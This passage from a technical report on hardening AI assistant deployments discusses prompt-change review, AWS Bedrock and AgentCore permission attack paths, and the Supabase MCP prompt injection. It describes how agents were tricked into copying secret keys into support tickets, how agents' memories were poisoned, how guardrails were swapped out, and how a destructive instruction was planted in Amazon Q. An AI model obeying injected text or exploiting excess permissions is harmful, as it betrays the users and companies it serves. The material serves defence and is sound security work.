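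AWS says a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running, while the intruder claims to have disabled it on purpose. Corey Quinn, an AWS commentator quoted by The Stack, argues that Amazon cannot know that nothing happened, because any record of deletions would be on customers' machines. The Stack also reports that people could see the faulty prompt running on some of those machines. AWS bases its claim on the code, which should fail the same way everywhere, so the claim depends less on customers' records than Quinn suggests. Either way, none of Amazon's safeguards stopped the instruction, and a more careful or more hostile intruder would have left out the error.

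AWS revoked and replaced the token, removed the code and issued version 1.85.0. One fix it offered customers was a filter that allows builds only for pull requests from trusted users. In January 2026, AWS disclosed in *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) that such filters on four of its own repositories had been too loose, and that an outsider who obtained a suitable account number could have gained administrative permissions. The security company Wiz had reported the flaw in August 2025 (The Hacker News, 2026), and AWS fixed it in September. Restricting who can start a build is useful, but limiting the token's permissions also protects the code when that restriction fails.

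### Dividing a prompt change into steps

Suppose the company with the staff assistant wants its system prompt to mention a new leave policy. An author writes the new text in a draft area, under a role that cannot write to the live prompt store. A different person then reviews the changes. The software rejects an approval from the author and cancels the reviewer's approval if anyone edits the draft afterwards.

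Next, an automated test gives the model the complete new prompt and a fixed set of questions, some about leave and some about unrelated topics such as travel expenses or a colleague's pay. If the answers are acceptable, a publishing program copies the approved text into the prompt store. The program has its own service account, the only one with permission to write there. If the company keeps its prompts in a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, only this account should have permission to edit managed prompts. The chat application checks the text's integrity each time it loads the prompt, and the company keeps the previous version so it can roll back.

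| Step | Grok, May 2025 | Grok, July 2025 | Amazon Q, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Unnamed, probably an employee | None; a code update revived old text | An outsider with a stolen token |
| Different reviewer | Bypassed | Not known | Bypassed; the token could commit directly |
| Automated tests | No sign that any caught the change | No sign that any caught the change | Test builds did not contain the planted text |
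| Publication by a separate account | Absent or bypassed | Not known | Automatic, but released what the intruder had added |
| Integrity check on loading | No sign of one | No sign of one | No sign of one |
| Rollback | xAI restored the earlier prompt | xAI disabled the bot after 16 hours | Customers had to install 1.85.0 |

A simple test would probably have caught the May change to Grok, since Grok brought up South Africa even when asked about HBO. The February change was harder to catch by testing because it affected only questions about misinformation, and a prompt that makes an assistant's advice slightly favour one supplier could pass every test. A reviewer who reads the prompt is more likely to catch changes like these.

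Tests also have to run on the version users will get. BeyondMachines reports that the intruder's code fetched the planted text only when Amazon built the production version. The Stack quotes Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, as saying that the text never had to enter the main branch, the official copy of the code. The intruder worked through an automation account and imitated the details of a harmless earlier change. A reviewer would therefore have had to notice an odd line in a packaging script without seeing the hostile text. The usual precaution is to build the release once, test that exact file and publish it.

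A separate publishing account still needs its own safeguards. Amazon already had an automated build system between its programmers and its customers, and the intruder stole that system's credential. A publishing account should accept only text with a recorded approval, and it should never run code from strangers. GitHub can enforce the approval rule with branch protection, which blocks unreviewed changes to the official copy. Matt Moore, technology chief at the security company Chainguard, told TechTarget that robust branch protection, signed commits or short-lived credentials might have made the attack impossible.

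### Signed and versioned prompts

A versioned prompt store saves each change as a new entry instead of overwriting the old prompt. Each entry has a version number, the full text, the time, the author and the reviewer. If the application also saves the version number with every conversation, the company can find all the answers that came from a bad prompt and recheck them.

The integrity check needs more than a version number. A hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text, changes if somebody alters a single comma, but a person who can edit the prompt table can also calculate and store a new hash. A digital signature lets the chat application detect such a change. The publishing program combines the hash with the prompt's name and version number, and signs the result with a private key that only it holds. The chat application has the matching public key, which can check signatures but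 cannot make them. If the text and signature don't match, the application refuses the prompt, loads the last version that passed and alerts someone.

With this check in place, an attacker who can write to the prompt table, as CodeWall says it could at McKinsey, can no longer insert their own text into the prompt. They could still cause an outage by deleting the entries, or restore an old prompt with a valid signature, perhaps one from before the company added the rule about pay. The application therefore has to check which version is current against a source the attacker cannot edit.

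Grok's July failure shows why the check should cover the whole prompt as the model receives it. xAI had presumably approved the deprecated instructions, so a signature on each piece of text could still have been valid. A signature on the assembled prompt would no longer have matched, unless the update also triggered a new signature. A prompt is harder to sign when the application fills in parts of it for each user, such as the date or the person's name. The company can then sign the fixed part and allow only certain values in the gaps.

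A valid signature doesn't mean that the text is good. AWS published the hash of version 1.84.0, which contained a destructive instruction, so that customers could recognise the bad release. If the release process had signed that file, the signature would have been valid too. An attacker who controls the chat application's server can also remove the signature check.

### What publishing a prompt can do

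Public prompts let outsiders notice a bad instruction and complain, which worked quickly in February 2025. Readers saw the instruction only once it was live, though, so publication could shorten the harm but not prevent it.

It also depends on the public copy of the prompt matching the one in use. Automatic publication, as Willison suggests, would keep the two the same, but other influences on the answers would remain hidden. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests in April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects further training or an adjustment to the model's output. The tests are only suggestive, because models also vary from one answer to the next, but Babuschkin accepted the call for more openness about such controls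 as a "good point".

Few companies would publish an internal assistant's prompt, but they can get much of the benefit by letting all staff read it and sending every change to a channel that several teams follow. The author of a change should not be able to turn off that notice.

### Urgent fixes and review afterwards

The obvious objection is that these steps slow down urgent repairs. A chatbot that is insulting people or giving out confidential data keeps doing harm until it is fixed, and the only reviewer may be asleep.

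The July failure gives this objection only limited support. xAI says it spent the time noticing the replies and then running experiments to find the lines responsible, and it mentions no wait for approval. A second person taking fifteen minutes to read the repair would have added less than 2% to the 16 hours. A week later, xAI made a quick change to stop Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025) links to the public record of that change, so xAI was able to act quickly and still leave something for others to inspect.

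Many urgent repairs need no new text. One person on call should be able to switch the assistant off or restore the last approved version without asking anyone, because neither action introduces unreviewed text. Versions that the company has withdrawn should not be available to restore, or a hurried rollback could repeat xAI's mistake with deprecated instructions. Rollback is much quicker for a prompt on the company's own servers than for one inside installed software. AWS could stop new downloads of version 1.84.0, but it had to ask existing users to update.

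If only new wording will help, the person on call can use an emergency role that expires after, say, an hour. The text still goes through the automated tests, the publishing program still signs and numbers it, and the reviewers get a message at once. Someone other than the author has to approve it by the end of the next working day. If nobody does, the publishing program automatically restores the previous version.

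An emergency path also lets people skip review, and they will be tempted to use it for ordinary changes. The xAI employee in February thought the change would help, and might well have called it urgent. A company can watch for misuse by counting how often each person uses the path and how often a reviewer later rejects the result. A stolen on-call password is a bigger problem, since the thief would have up to an hour to publish anything that passed the tests. Requiring two people on call to approve emergency text would remove most of that risk, but a small company may not have enough staff to do this.

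## Amazon Bedrock: what happens when separate permissions are granted together

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models and connecting them to company data, has separate permissions for editing prompts, reading them and keeping records. A company that keeps its assistant's prompts in its own database has to create separate roles for these jobs itself. In AWS, a policy attached to a role lists the operations the role may perform and on which resources. A permission usually has the same name as the operation it controls, as AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock Agentcore* explains. An administrator can therefore split the power to edit prompts, change safety filters and redirect logs among three people, or give all of it to one program.

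### Eight attack paths and the permissions behind them

In a March 2026 article in The Hacker News, Eli Shparaga, a researcher at the security company XM Cyber, described eight ways to attack an assistant built on Bedrock. Each requires the attacker to already have some permission in the victim's AWS account, perhaps through a stolen key.

| Permission | Store affected | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
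| `bedrock:PutModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration`, or `s3:DeleteObject` or `logs:DeleteLogStream` | Logs of what users and the model wrote | The attacker receives every later prompt, or deletes evidence |
| `s3:GetObject`, or the right to read and decrypt a stored password | Source documents of the knowledge base | The attacker reads documents without using the assistant, or logs in to a connected service such as SharePoint |
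| `bedrock:GetKnowledgeBase`, together with the index's credentials | The searchable index of chunks | Full administrative control of the index |
| `bedrock:UpdateAgent` or `bedrock:CreateAgent`, with `bedrock:CreateAgentActionGroup` | An agent's instructions and tools | The agent reveals its instructions, or gains a malicious tool |
| `lambda:UpdateFunctionCode` or `lambda:PublishLayer` | The code behind an agent's tools | Ordinary tool calls run the attacker's code |
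| `bedrock:UpdateFlow` | The fixed steps of a workflow | The workflow copies data to the attacker or skips an authorisation check |
| `bedrock:UpdateGuardrail` or `bedrock:DeleteGuardrail` | Safety filters | The filters let through what they used to block |
| `bedrock:UpdatePrompt` | Shared prompts | Every application that uses the prompt follows the attacker's text |

None of these paths requires a flaw in Bedrock. An attacker with `UpdatePrompt`, for example, uses the permission for its intended purpose, which is to change prompts. The article comes from a commercial partner of the site, but its main claims follow from what each permission is meant to allow.

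Several of the permissions belong to other AWS services. Source documents are often stored in S3, AWS's file storage service, and many agents' tools run in Lambda, which executes small programs on request. An administrator who reviewed only the permissions that begin with "bedrock" would miss that someone can replace the code behind those tools.

As with Lilli, a changed prompt takes effect without a new release of the application. An application that uses one fixed version of a prompt should be safer, because the attacker would also have to change which version it uses.

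### One identity with prompts, filters and logs

Suppose the staff assistant runs on Bedrock. A guardrail, Bedrock's name for a safety filter, removes personal data from its answers, and security staff read a log of its conversations. A thief steals a credential that can only edit prompts and adds an instruction to include colleagues' home addresses in answers. The guardrail should remove most of the addresses, and security staff can see the rest in the log. If the guardrail stops 80% of the bad answers and security staff notice 70% of those that get through, 6% are neither stopped nor noticed.

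If the same credential can also change guardrails and logging, the thief can turn off the filter for personal data and then send the logs to their own storage. The security staff then have no logs to read, and the thief receives whatever employees type from then on. Together, these changes raise the 6% to 100%.

Shparaga slightly overstates the damage in writing that deleting the logs removes the forensic trail entirely. AWS CloudTrail separately records operations in an account and should still show which identity changed the prompt, the guardrail and the log destination. It would not show what the assistant then told people. It helps only if the stolen credential cannot be used to turn it off and someone checks the record.

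One identity often gets every Bedrock permission because AWS offers ready-made policies that cover a whole service. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* lists one of them, `AmazonBedrockFullAccess`, as an option for development and recommends a narrower custom policy for production.

An attacker may be able to bypass a guardrail without permission to edit it. In *Novel Bedrock Attack Techniques*, Parizer and Peleg (2026), of the security company Varonis, describe a company with separate AWS accounts for development and production. An application could use a guardrail from any account in the organisation, so an attacker could replace the strict production guardrail with a permissive one from another account. The remedy is a production policy that requires one specific guardrail. Parizer and Peleg also recommend explicitly denying access to the passwords that connect a knowledge base to services such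 as SharePoint, because an unrelated role with overly broad permissions may otherwise be able to read them.

### The default role in the AgentCore toolkit

AgentCore is the part of Bedrock that hosts agents. The launch command in AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore creates what a new agent needs: somewhere to run, a memory for its conversations, a repository for its container image (the packaged copy of its program and files) and a role to run under. In April 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that this role gave each agent access to the other agents in the same AWS account.

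The cause was the wildcard, an asterisk that a policy can use to cover every resource of a given type instead of naming one. The toolkit's policy used wildcards for four types of resource, so an agent could read and write any memory, download any container image, call any other agent and use any code interpreter, an isolated environment where agents run code they have written.

The excess grows quickly with the number of agents. Twenty agents that each use their own memory need 20 pairings of agent and memory. The default role allows 20 × 20 = 400, so 380 are unnecessary.

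### How the permissions combined

Unit 42 assumes that the attacker already controls one agent. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-4269* describes a separate flaw that could give an attacker that control. Toolkit versions before 0.1.13 did not verify who owned the storage used in a build, which could let an outsider insert code into an agent. That code could then act with the agent's full permissions because, as AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns, any code inside an agent's virtual machine can fetch the credentials of its role.

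The attacker uses those credentials to log in to the image registry and download the image of a more valuable agent, which includes that agent's source code. In Unit 42's test, the image also contained a settings file with the identifier of the second agent's memory. The attacker can then give that identifier to the memory service, still under the first agent's role, and read the second agent's conversations or add false ones.

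Both permissions have ordinary uses: AgentCore must download an agent's image to start the agent, and an agent with a memory must read and write it. Limiting either permission to the agent's own resources would have stopped this attack, but limiting memory access is the stronger protection. An attacker who can't download the image may still find the memory's identifier elsewhere, but can't use it if the role has no access to the other memory.

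An attacker can also get beyond the first agent through a code interpreter. A custom interpreter runs whatever code the caller sends, under its own role. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* pointed out in 2025 that anyone who can invoke such an interpreter can in effect use its role. Suppose one of the company's agents answers questions about leave, and another analyses pay with an interpreter that can open the salary files. With the default role, an attacker in the leave agent can send code to the pay agent's interpreter and read the salaries, even though the leave agent has no permission to open those files. Login tokens in Bain's activity log similarly gave an account access beyond its own permissions.

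The permission to call other agents creates a confused deputy problem. The leave agent can ask the pay agent for a report, and the pay agent will use its own tools and permissions to prepare it.

*AgentCore or AgentSore* (Torkura, June 2026) reports a test of all four routes in a real AWS account. Torkura's company, Mitigant, sells such tests. Torkura created an attacking agent with the toolkit's role and a victim agent, and the attack itself took less than a minute. A single request returned the victim's conversation history. The attacker also planted an instruction in the victim's memory, and it survived into later sessions because AgentCore turns conversations into long-term records. The test confirms that the permissions work as written, but it can't show how many companies run real agents under this role.

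Torkura found that, by default, CloudTrail does not record reads and writes of an agent's memory, code interpreter sessions or calls between agents. A company can pay to record them, but AWS hides the contents. An investigator could then prove that one agent had written to another's memory, but not see what it wrote.

### Why the memory's identifier was not a boundary

In Unit 42's example, the identifier consisted of the agent's name, a short label and ten random-looking letters. If each of the ten characters can be any digit or any letter in either case, there are

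62¹⁰ ≈ 8.4 × 10¹⁷

possibilities. At a thousand guesses a second, an attacker would need about 27 million years to try them all. But the identifier was written in plain text inside an image that every agent could download, so the attacker didn't have to guess.

Programs need identifiers to find things, so developers put them in settings files, logs and error messages. Jinno (2026), in *I tried the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory that now supports resource-based policies*, notes that the toolkit passes the identifier to the agent as an environment variable, a setting that a program reads while it runs. Torkura recommends supplying it this way and keeping it out of the image. That would remove one copy, but a role with permission to list the account's memories could still find the identifier.

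Unlike one of Hardy's capabilities, the identifier did not grant access. AgentCore bases access on the caller's permissions, and the wildcard had already granted permission for every memory, so the attacker needed the identifier only to specify which one to open.

Since March 2026, AWS has let customers attach a policy to the memory. Jinno wrote one that denied eight operations to every role except the agent's own. AWS then refused Jinno's personal credentials, while the agent could still recall an earlier conversation. An explicit denial overrides any permission, as AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* explains, so such a policy can stop an attacker who has both the identifier and a wildcard role. Jinno's policy did not cover the batch operations that create and update records, so someone using a role with permission for those could still plant a false memory.

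### The argument over insecure defaults

Unit 42 reported its findings to AWS in November 2025. AWS did not dispute them, and its security team told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles do not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". AWS also added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing. AWS's published policy is that customers are responsible for their own access controls.

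There is a reasonable case for broad permissions in a starter kit. Developers who are trying out a service don't yet know what their agent will need, and after repeated access errors they may give it an administrator's role. AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* says that the permissions needed to deploy a project vary too much for one narrow policy to fit every project. The wildcards also apply only within the AWS account, so an attacker would find little worth taking if the account held only test agents and invented data.

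This defence works better for some wildcards than for others. A developer may well add a code interpreter or a second agent later, and would then have to change a narrow role. But for memories and images, the insecure default gives developers almost no extra convenience, because the toolkit has just created the agent's memory and image repository and could name them in the policy without asking the developer anything. AWS did this elsewhere in the toolkit, where the role that builds an agent's image can upload it to only one repository. The toolkit also creates a separate role for running each agent, so narrower permissions would not have required more roles.

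A warning in the documentation is also a weak control, because it doesn't change existing roles, and people who launched an agent before the warning appeared had no reason to return to the page. Sonrai Security's *AWS Bedrock Agent Permissions* argues that an agent's role reflects how the agent was built and that fitting it to production takes deliberate work. Without that work, a successful test agent gets real users and keeps its test permissions. AWS can fairly expect companies to write their own policies for production, but it knows that many people keep the defaults.

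### What has changed in the toolkit

The toolkit is still available, but AWS's *Bedrock AgentCore Starter Toolkit* describes it as "no longer the recommended starting point". AWS now directs new projects to a different command-line tool, the AgentCore CLI. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the CLI became generally available in March 2026 and reached version 1.0 in October.

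Changing tools does not remove the need to check permissions. AWS says that policies created by the newer tool are also meant only for development and testing. The release notes, which run to November 2026, contain no mention of a narrower role in the old toolkit, and Torkura was still using the wildcard version in June. A company that has ever used the old toolkit should therefore inspect the roles in its account, whichever tool it uses now.

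AWS publishes a sample role for running agents that is narrower than the one Unit 42 found, with no access to memories or code interpreters. But it still lets an agent download every container image in the account's region, which was the first step of Unit 42's chain. AWS recommends limiting this to the agent's own repository in production. The sample also lets an agent obtain access tokens for any user identifier it supplies, without proof that the user has logged in. AWS advises production applications that have signed login tokens to deny this operation.

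### Separate roles for deploying, running and logging

Deploying an agent requires much broader permissions than running one. The policy that AWS gives developers for the toolkit lets them create roles, attach permissions to them, build images and assign the roles to agents. Unless something else limits those permissions, a developer or anyone who steals a deployment credential could create a role with almost any permission and run an agent under it.

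A running agent needs none of these permissions. In another case study by Parizer and Peleg, the attacker exploits a flaw in an agent's server, moves to a runtime role with too many permissions, and takes control of the AWS account. They advise separating deployment permissions from workload permissions.

A permission ceiling, which AWS calls a permissions boundary, limits the effect of mistakes in that separation. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends one for every agent's role. A role can use only permissions that appear in both its own policy and the ceiling. If a developer gives the leave agent full access to Bedrock but the ceiling leaves out prompt editing, the agent can't edit prompts. This works only if the developer can't change or remove the ceiling.

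A single upper limit on permissions for all agents would not necessarily have stopped Unit 42's attack. The limit has to let each agent use a memory, and if it does so with a wildcard, it allows every memory. Each agent's own policy therefore still needs to name its memory, repository and interpreter. AWS recommends wildcards only where the customer intends to allow every resource of that type.

One workable division for the staff assistant would use four identities:

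| Identity | What it needs | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Running role | Call the model, search the knowledge base, use its own memory, add log entries | Editing prompts, guardrails or roles; deleting logs |
| Deployment role | Publish approved code and prompts, assign a running role below the ceiling | Changing the ceiling, guardrails or log settings |
| Guardrail administrator | Edit safety filters | Editing prompts or log settings |
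| Log administrator | Set where logs go and how long they stay | Editing prompts or guardrails |

The deployment role still depends on people reviewing the prompts it publishes, as the Grok and Amazon Q incidents showed. A small company without four people for these jobs could let one person administer both guardrails and prompts, but should then give the logs to somebody else, even an outside contractor, because it would need them to discover that person's mistakes.

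AWS's sample running role partly follows this division, since it can add log entries but not delete them. But its permission covers every agent's logs, so a compromised agent could put misleading entries in another agent's log. Since July 2026, new agents in supported regions send their activity traces to their own log group by default, which makes it easier to limit each agent's access to its own records.

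Even a role scoped to one agent may cover too much if many people use that agent. AWS explains that the role an agent runs under applies to everything the agent does. For a particular task, the agent's code can request temporary credentials with fewer permissions, which AWS suggests should last 15 to 60 minutes. These credentials limit what a tricked model can do through its tools. They protect much less against an attacker whose code runs inside the agent, because that code can fetch the original role's credentials. In October 2026, AWS added a way to restrict each session to its own data even when several sessions share a role.

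Code interpreters remain harder to protect individually. AWS's list of resources that can have their own access policies includes memories and agents but not interpreters. Sonrai Security suggests an organisation-wide rule that denies a sensitive interpreter to every role except the intended one, but objects that ordinary developers can't add such a rule without asking a central team. The same restriction prevents an attacker with a developer's credential from removing the rule.

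## Supabase: an agent that reads strangers' text with a developer's privileges

In 2025, the AI security company General Analysis showed how someone who could only fill in a support form might get secrets out of a company's database. The company's own AI agent would fetch them, because it read the form while using a role with access to every table. Unit 42's attack on AgentCore, by contrast, starts with an agent that the attacker already controls.

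The database was on Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases for app developers. The developer in the demonstration used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Cursor connected to Supabase through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to outside tools. Supabase's MCP server, the program that provides these tools, includes one that runs whatever SQL the model writes.

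### Which role acted at each step

The researchers set up a customer support system with one table for tickets, another for the messages in them, and a third, `integration_tokens`, for secret keys. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack in which a customer's message contained instructions for Cursor's agent to read the token table and add its contents to the same ticket. When the developer asked the agent to list the latest tickets, it read the message and could be tricked into following those instructions. The customer could then read the keys by reopening the ticket.

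Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, published by a company that sells access controls for agents, identifies the role behind each step:

| Step | Role | Why the database allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker posts a message | `anon` | Customers may create their own tickets and messages |
| The agent fetches the ticket | `service_role` | The role can read every table |
| The agent reads the keys | `service_role` | The role can read every table |
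| The agent adds the keys to the ticket | `service_role` | The role can write to every table |
| The attacker reads the ticket | The customer's usual access | Customers may see their own tickets |

Cursor's agent was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The attacker never logged in to the database, sent it a command or gained a new privilege. Parameterised queries would not have helped, because the database correctly stored the message as text and the agent wrote the later commands itself.

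The attacker named the table in the message, and an outsider might not know that name. But Pomerium says the agent loads the database's structure before it fetches the ticket, so a vaguer request for any stored keys might also have worked.

Listing tickets requires little access. The human support staff in the demonstration had their own role, which could see and answer tickets but not open sensitive tables. If the agent had used that role, the database would have blocked it from reading the keys. An attacker might still have tricked the agent into copying other customers' messages into the ticket, since support staff need to read those.

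### Why both accounts of row-level security are true

General Analysis stressed that `service_role` bypasses row-level security. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that MCP does not bypass it and that it remains "fully enforced", though an MCP server may operate with higher privileges, as it did here. Supabase adds that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP.

Both accounts of row-level security are correct. PostgreSQL applied its row policies to the customer's role, which could create only the customer's own tickets and messages. But it doesn't apply them to `service_role`, and Supabase's *Postgres Roles* describes that role as intended to bypass them, so a stricter policy on the token table would not have restricted the agent. To judge whether an agent is safe, a company needs to check which role the agent connects under as well as whether row-level security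 is on.

The absence of reported leaks is hard to interpret. General Analysis demonstrated the attack on a system it had built itself, which showed that the attack was possible but not that anyone had used it. However, a real victim could easily miss the attack, because the queries would come from the developer's own connection. Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP* points out that the attacker could also delete the message after copying the keys.

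### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Most attacks of this kind rely on a user combining several MCP servers, but Willison noted three weeks later that Supabase's server provided all three capabilities. The agent didn't need an internet connection to send the keys out, because it could write them into a row that the customer's page displayed.

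Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, so the trifecta is a useful test for proposed remedies. But the test covers only theft. An agent that reads hostile text and can write to a database might still delete or falsify records without sending anything out.

| Remedy | Ingredient it removes | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | The way out through database writes | Another tool sends the data out |
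| Project scoping | Private data in other projects | The agent leaks data from the chosen project |
| Manual approval | None | The developer approves without reading |
| Warnings around query results | None | The model ignores the warning |
| Non-production data | Private data | Someone has copied working keys into the test database |
| Separate models for tickets and queries | Untrusted text, for the model that writes queries | The attacker's text passes from one model to the other |

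Project scoping would not have stopped the demonstration, because the tickets and the keys were in the same database. Scoping matters more to a developer with several projects. Supabase recommends using both project scoping and read-only mode by default, but they are options in the server's web address, and an address without them gives the agent read and write access to every project in the account.

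### Where read-only access still leaks

In read-only mode, Supabase runs the agent's SQL as a database user that cannot write. It also turns off tools that make other changes, such as the one that deploys code. Read-only mode would have stopped the attack as General Analysis described it, because the agent could have read the keys but not posted them.

Willison nevertheless sees "enormous risk" in a read-only connection, and Supabase agrees that prompt injection remains the main concern. The agent can still read the keys, so the attacker needs only another way to send them out, which a coding agent often has. An agent that can open web pages can put a key in the address of a page on the attacker's server, and one that edits code can write the key into a file that the developer later publishes. Supabase's setting can't prevent either because it controls only Supabase's own tools, so the developer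 has to check for the trifecta across everything the agent can do.

A read-only mode also has to be enforced. Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL was meant to be read-only, but Datadog Security Labs found that it could be made to execute arbitrary SQL. Anthropic has since archived it. Supabase's method is safer because the database itself blocks writes, so the MCP server doesn't have to detect every dangerous command.

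Even a query that only asks for data can call a function that has side effects. Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* explains that Cloud SQL's read-only mode separately blocks certain functions of this kind, including one that ends other users' connections. It also blocks foreign data wrappers, which link a database to outside data sources. Supabase normally asks for confirmation before an agent runs a notebook (a saved set of queries) that changes data, but not if the change happens inside a function called by a SELECT. An agent with access to notebooks can run SQL even when the ordinary database tools are turned off.

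### Approval, warnings and test data

Manual approval could have stopped the attack in the demonstration. A developer who had asked for a list of tickets would have seen a request to read a table of tokens, which should look odd. But Supabase expects users to tire of approving requests, and warns that part of a command may be off the screen.

Supabase's server now also prompts for confirmation when it detects destructive SQL. This would probably not have caught the attack, which only read one table and added a row to another. Some coding tools can answer such prompts automatically, and developers may see fewer approval requests in future. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans for Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode, the software decides which actions need no approval from the user.

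Supabase also wraps query results in instructions not to follow commands in the data. It tested this on weaker models, which are easier to trick, and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. It concluded that these measures reduced but did not eliminate the risk. An attacker whose first message fails can submit another ticket with different wording.

Supabase's main advice in 2025 was that developers should never connect an agent to production data, the live data of real customers. If a test database contains only invented keys, an attacker gains nothing by stealing them. But Supabase acknowledged that many "vibe coders", who build apps mostly by asking an AI to write them, have no separate test database. Developers also need live data for some tasks, such as checking a customer's records to investigate a complaint.

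Supabase has since relaxed its advice. In an earlier version of its documentation, it said that its MCP server was only for development and testing. It now allows a connection to a production project when the task requires it, with project scoping, read-only mode and the narrowest query that answers the question. This is more realistic, but it puts private data back within the agent's reach, so the role's permissions matter more.

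### Separating tickets from secrets

Supabase suggests CaMeL for developers who run the model themselves. This design keeps untrusted data away from the model that controls the tools. In the support system, a model without tools could read each ticket and return its number and a category from a fixed list. Another model could write the queries without seeing the customer's words. An ordinary program between them would reject anything except a valid number and category. If the program passed on a written summary instead, the summary could contain the attacker's instructions.

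Tansive, an open-source system for running agents under access rules, separates roles instead of models. Its developer recreated the support system with three roles:

| Role | Customers' messages | Secret keys |
|---|---|---|
| Support engineer | Yes | No |
| App developer | Yes | No |
| Operations engineer | No | Yes |

A script checked each SQL command before Tansive passed it to Supabase. It blocked the app developer from reading the keys and the operations engineer from reading customers' messages. Tansive's developer says PostgreSQL roles could have imposed the same limits. Roles would also be more reliable, because the database would check access to each table however the command was written.

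This division has two gaps. The app developer role can use every table except the keys, so an attacker could still steal any other private data in the project. The published settings for the operations role block the messages table but not the tickets table, which could contain customers' words if they write their own ticket titles.

Users switch between the roles with a toggle in Cursor. If someone reads a hostile ticket as a support engineer and then switches to the operations role in the same conversation, the model still has the ticket's text and can now access the keys. The user therefore needs to start a new conversation after each switch.

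### The same excess privilege without a model

A flaw in Supabase Studio, the web dashboard for managing these databases, shows how excess privilege can cause similar damage without an AI agent. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SXD0NN2P* (2026), a link to Studio's table editor could include a filter for which rows to show, and Studio copied one kind of filter value straight into its SQL command. If a logged-in user opened a malicious link, the page would immediately run the attacker's SQL with the dashboard's elevated privileges. The attacker would need the project's identifier and the table's number, but not a password.

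Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw by analysing the source code, but Anthropic had not reproduced it on a running system. Supabase released a fix on 3 May 2026, a day before Anthropic notified the company, and Anthropic published the details in August.

Loading a page of rows requires only read access, but Anthropic says the injected SQL could have created a new database login for the attacker. Studio can run queries under a different role but doesn't by default. A read-only role for loading pages would have stopped the attacker from creating a login or changing data directly, though it would not have fixed the injection flaw.

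The damage also depended on where Studio was running. According to Supabase's *Postgres Roles*, dashboard queries on Supabase's own service run as `postgres`, which has not had superuser access since 2022. Companies that hosted Studio themselves still had the older, more powerful role by default when Supabase fixed the flaw. Supabase (2026) announced that it would change this default in June.

In both cases, someone with high privileges did something routine, and the attacker's text took effect through that person's connection. Supabase could repair Studio by making its code distinguish trusted SQL from ordinary text, but prompt injection has no equally complete fix, as David C argues.

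### Which finer permissions now exist

In September 2025, Supabase promised access tokens with permissions for particular tools and data. At the time, a personal access token, which a developer can use to connect the MCP server, could do anything its owner's account could do. On 10 August 2026, Supabase began offering narrower tokens to a small group of users, but they did not yet work with the MCP server (Supabase, 2026). Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* shows that they now work with the server. Developers can limit a token to one project and to the tools they choose.

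Data permissions are still coarse. They distinguish reading from writing, but the documentation lists none for individual tables or rows. In the demonstration, a token that could query the tickets could also have queried the keys. Developers can still create tokens with full access, and those who have to register their coding tool with Supabase manually must grant it write access to everything the permissions cover.

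Supabase also promised a "production mode" that would restrict riskier behaviour around real customer data, but its MCP documentation does not describe one. Supabase offers a separate MCP server for PostgREST, the program that handles apps' requests to the database. An agent connected through PostgREST as a logged-in user is subject to row-level security, unless someone gives it the `service_role` key.

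Supabase's *Feature Preview* describes another option, temporary database access under a chosen role. The access can be set to expire after between a few minutes and 90 days. A team could create a role that can read only tickets and give a developer access to it for an afternoon. But the main MCP server has no setting for choosing a database role, so the developer would have to connect the agent another way.

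## Microsoft 365 Copilot: retrieving only what the person asking may read

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office software, takes its permissions from the person asking. Two employees who ask it the same question may therefore get answers based on different documents. The agent in the Supabase demonstration, by contrast, used the same powerful role whatever text it was reading.

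This approach, permission-aware retrieval, is much safer than a shared role. But it relies on file permissions the customer set, often years earlier and without an assistant in mind. It also can't prevent an outsider from misusing the asking employee's access through text that the assistant reads.

### How Copilot decides what to retrieve

Suppose a company has a leave policy that everyone can read and a restructuring plan that only its personnel directors can read. When the ingestion program cuts these documents into chunks, it also has to record who may read each chunk, usually as a list of users and groups. When an employee asks a question, the system uses her login to identify her and her groups. It then removes every chunk whose list includes neither her nor any of her groups before passing anything to the model.

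The model can't reveal a chunk that it never received, however someone words the question. An instruction in the system prompt not to discuss the restructuring plan would be much weaker, because the plan would already be in the model's input.

Copilot searches a semantic index, which stores the meaning of each text as a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. One index covers the text files on all of a company's SharePoint sites, where staff store and share documents, but a file appears in an employee's results only if she already has access to it. Her mailbox has a separate, personal index. According to Microsoft, Copilot's access to data is "always scoped to the signed-in user's permissions", and Copilot also follows the customer's rules on multifactor login and approved devices. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*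 reports that Microsoft kept the permissions rule when it updated its privacy guidance in August 2026.

### What Microsoft leaves to the customer

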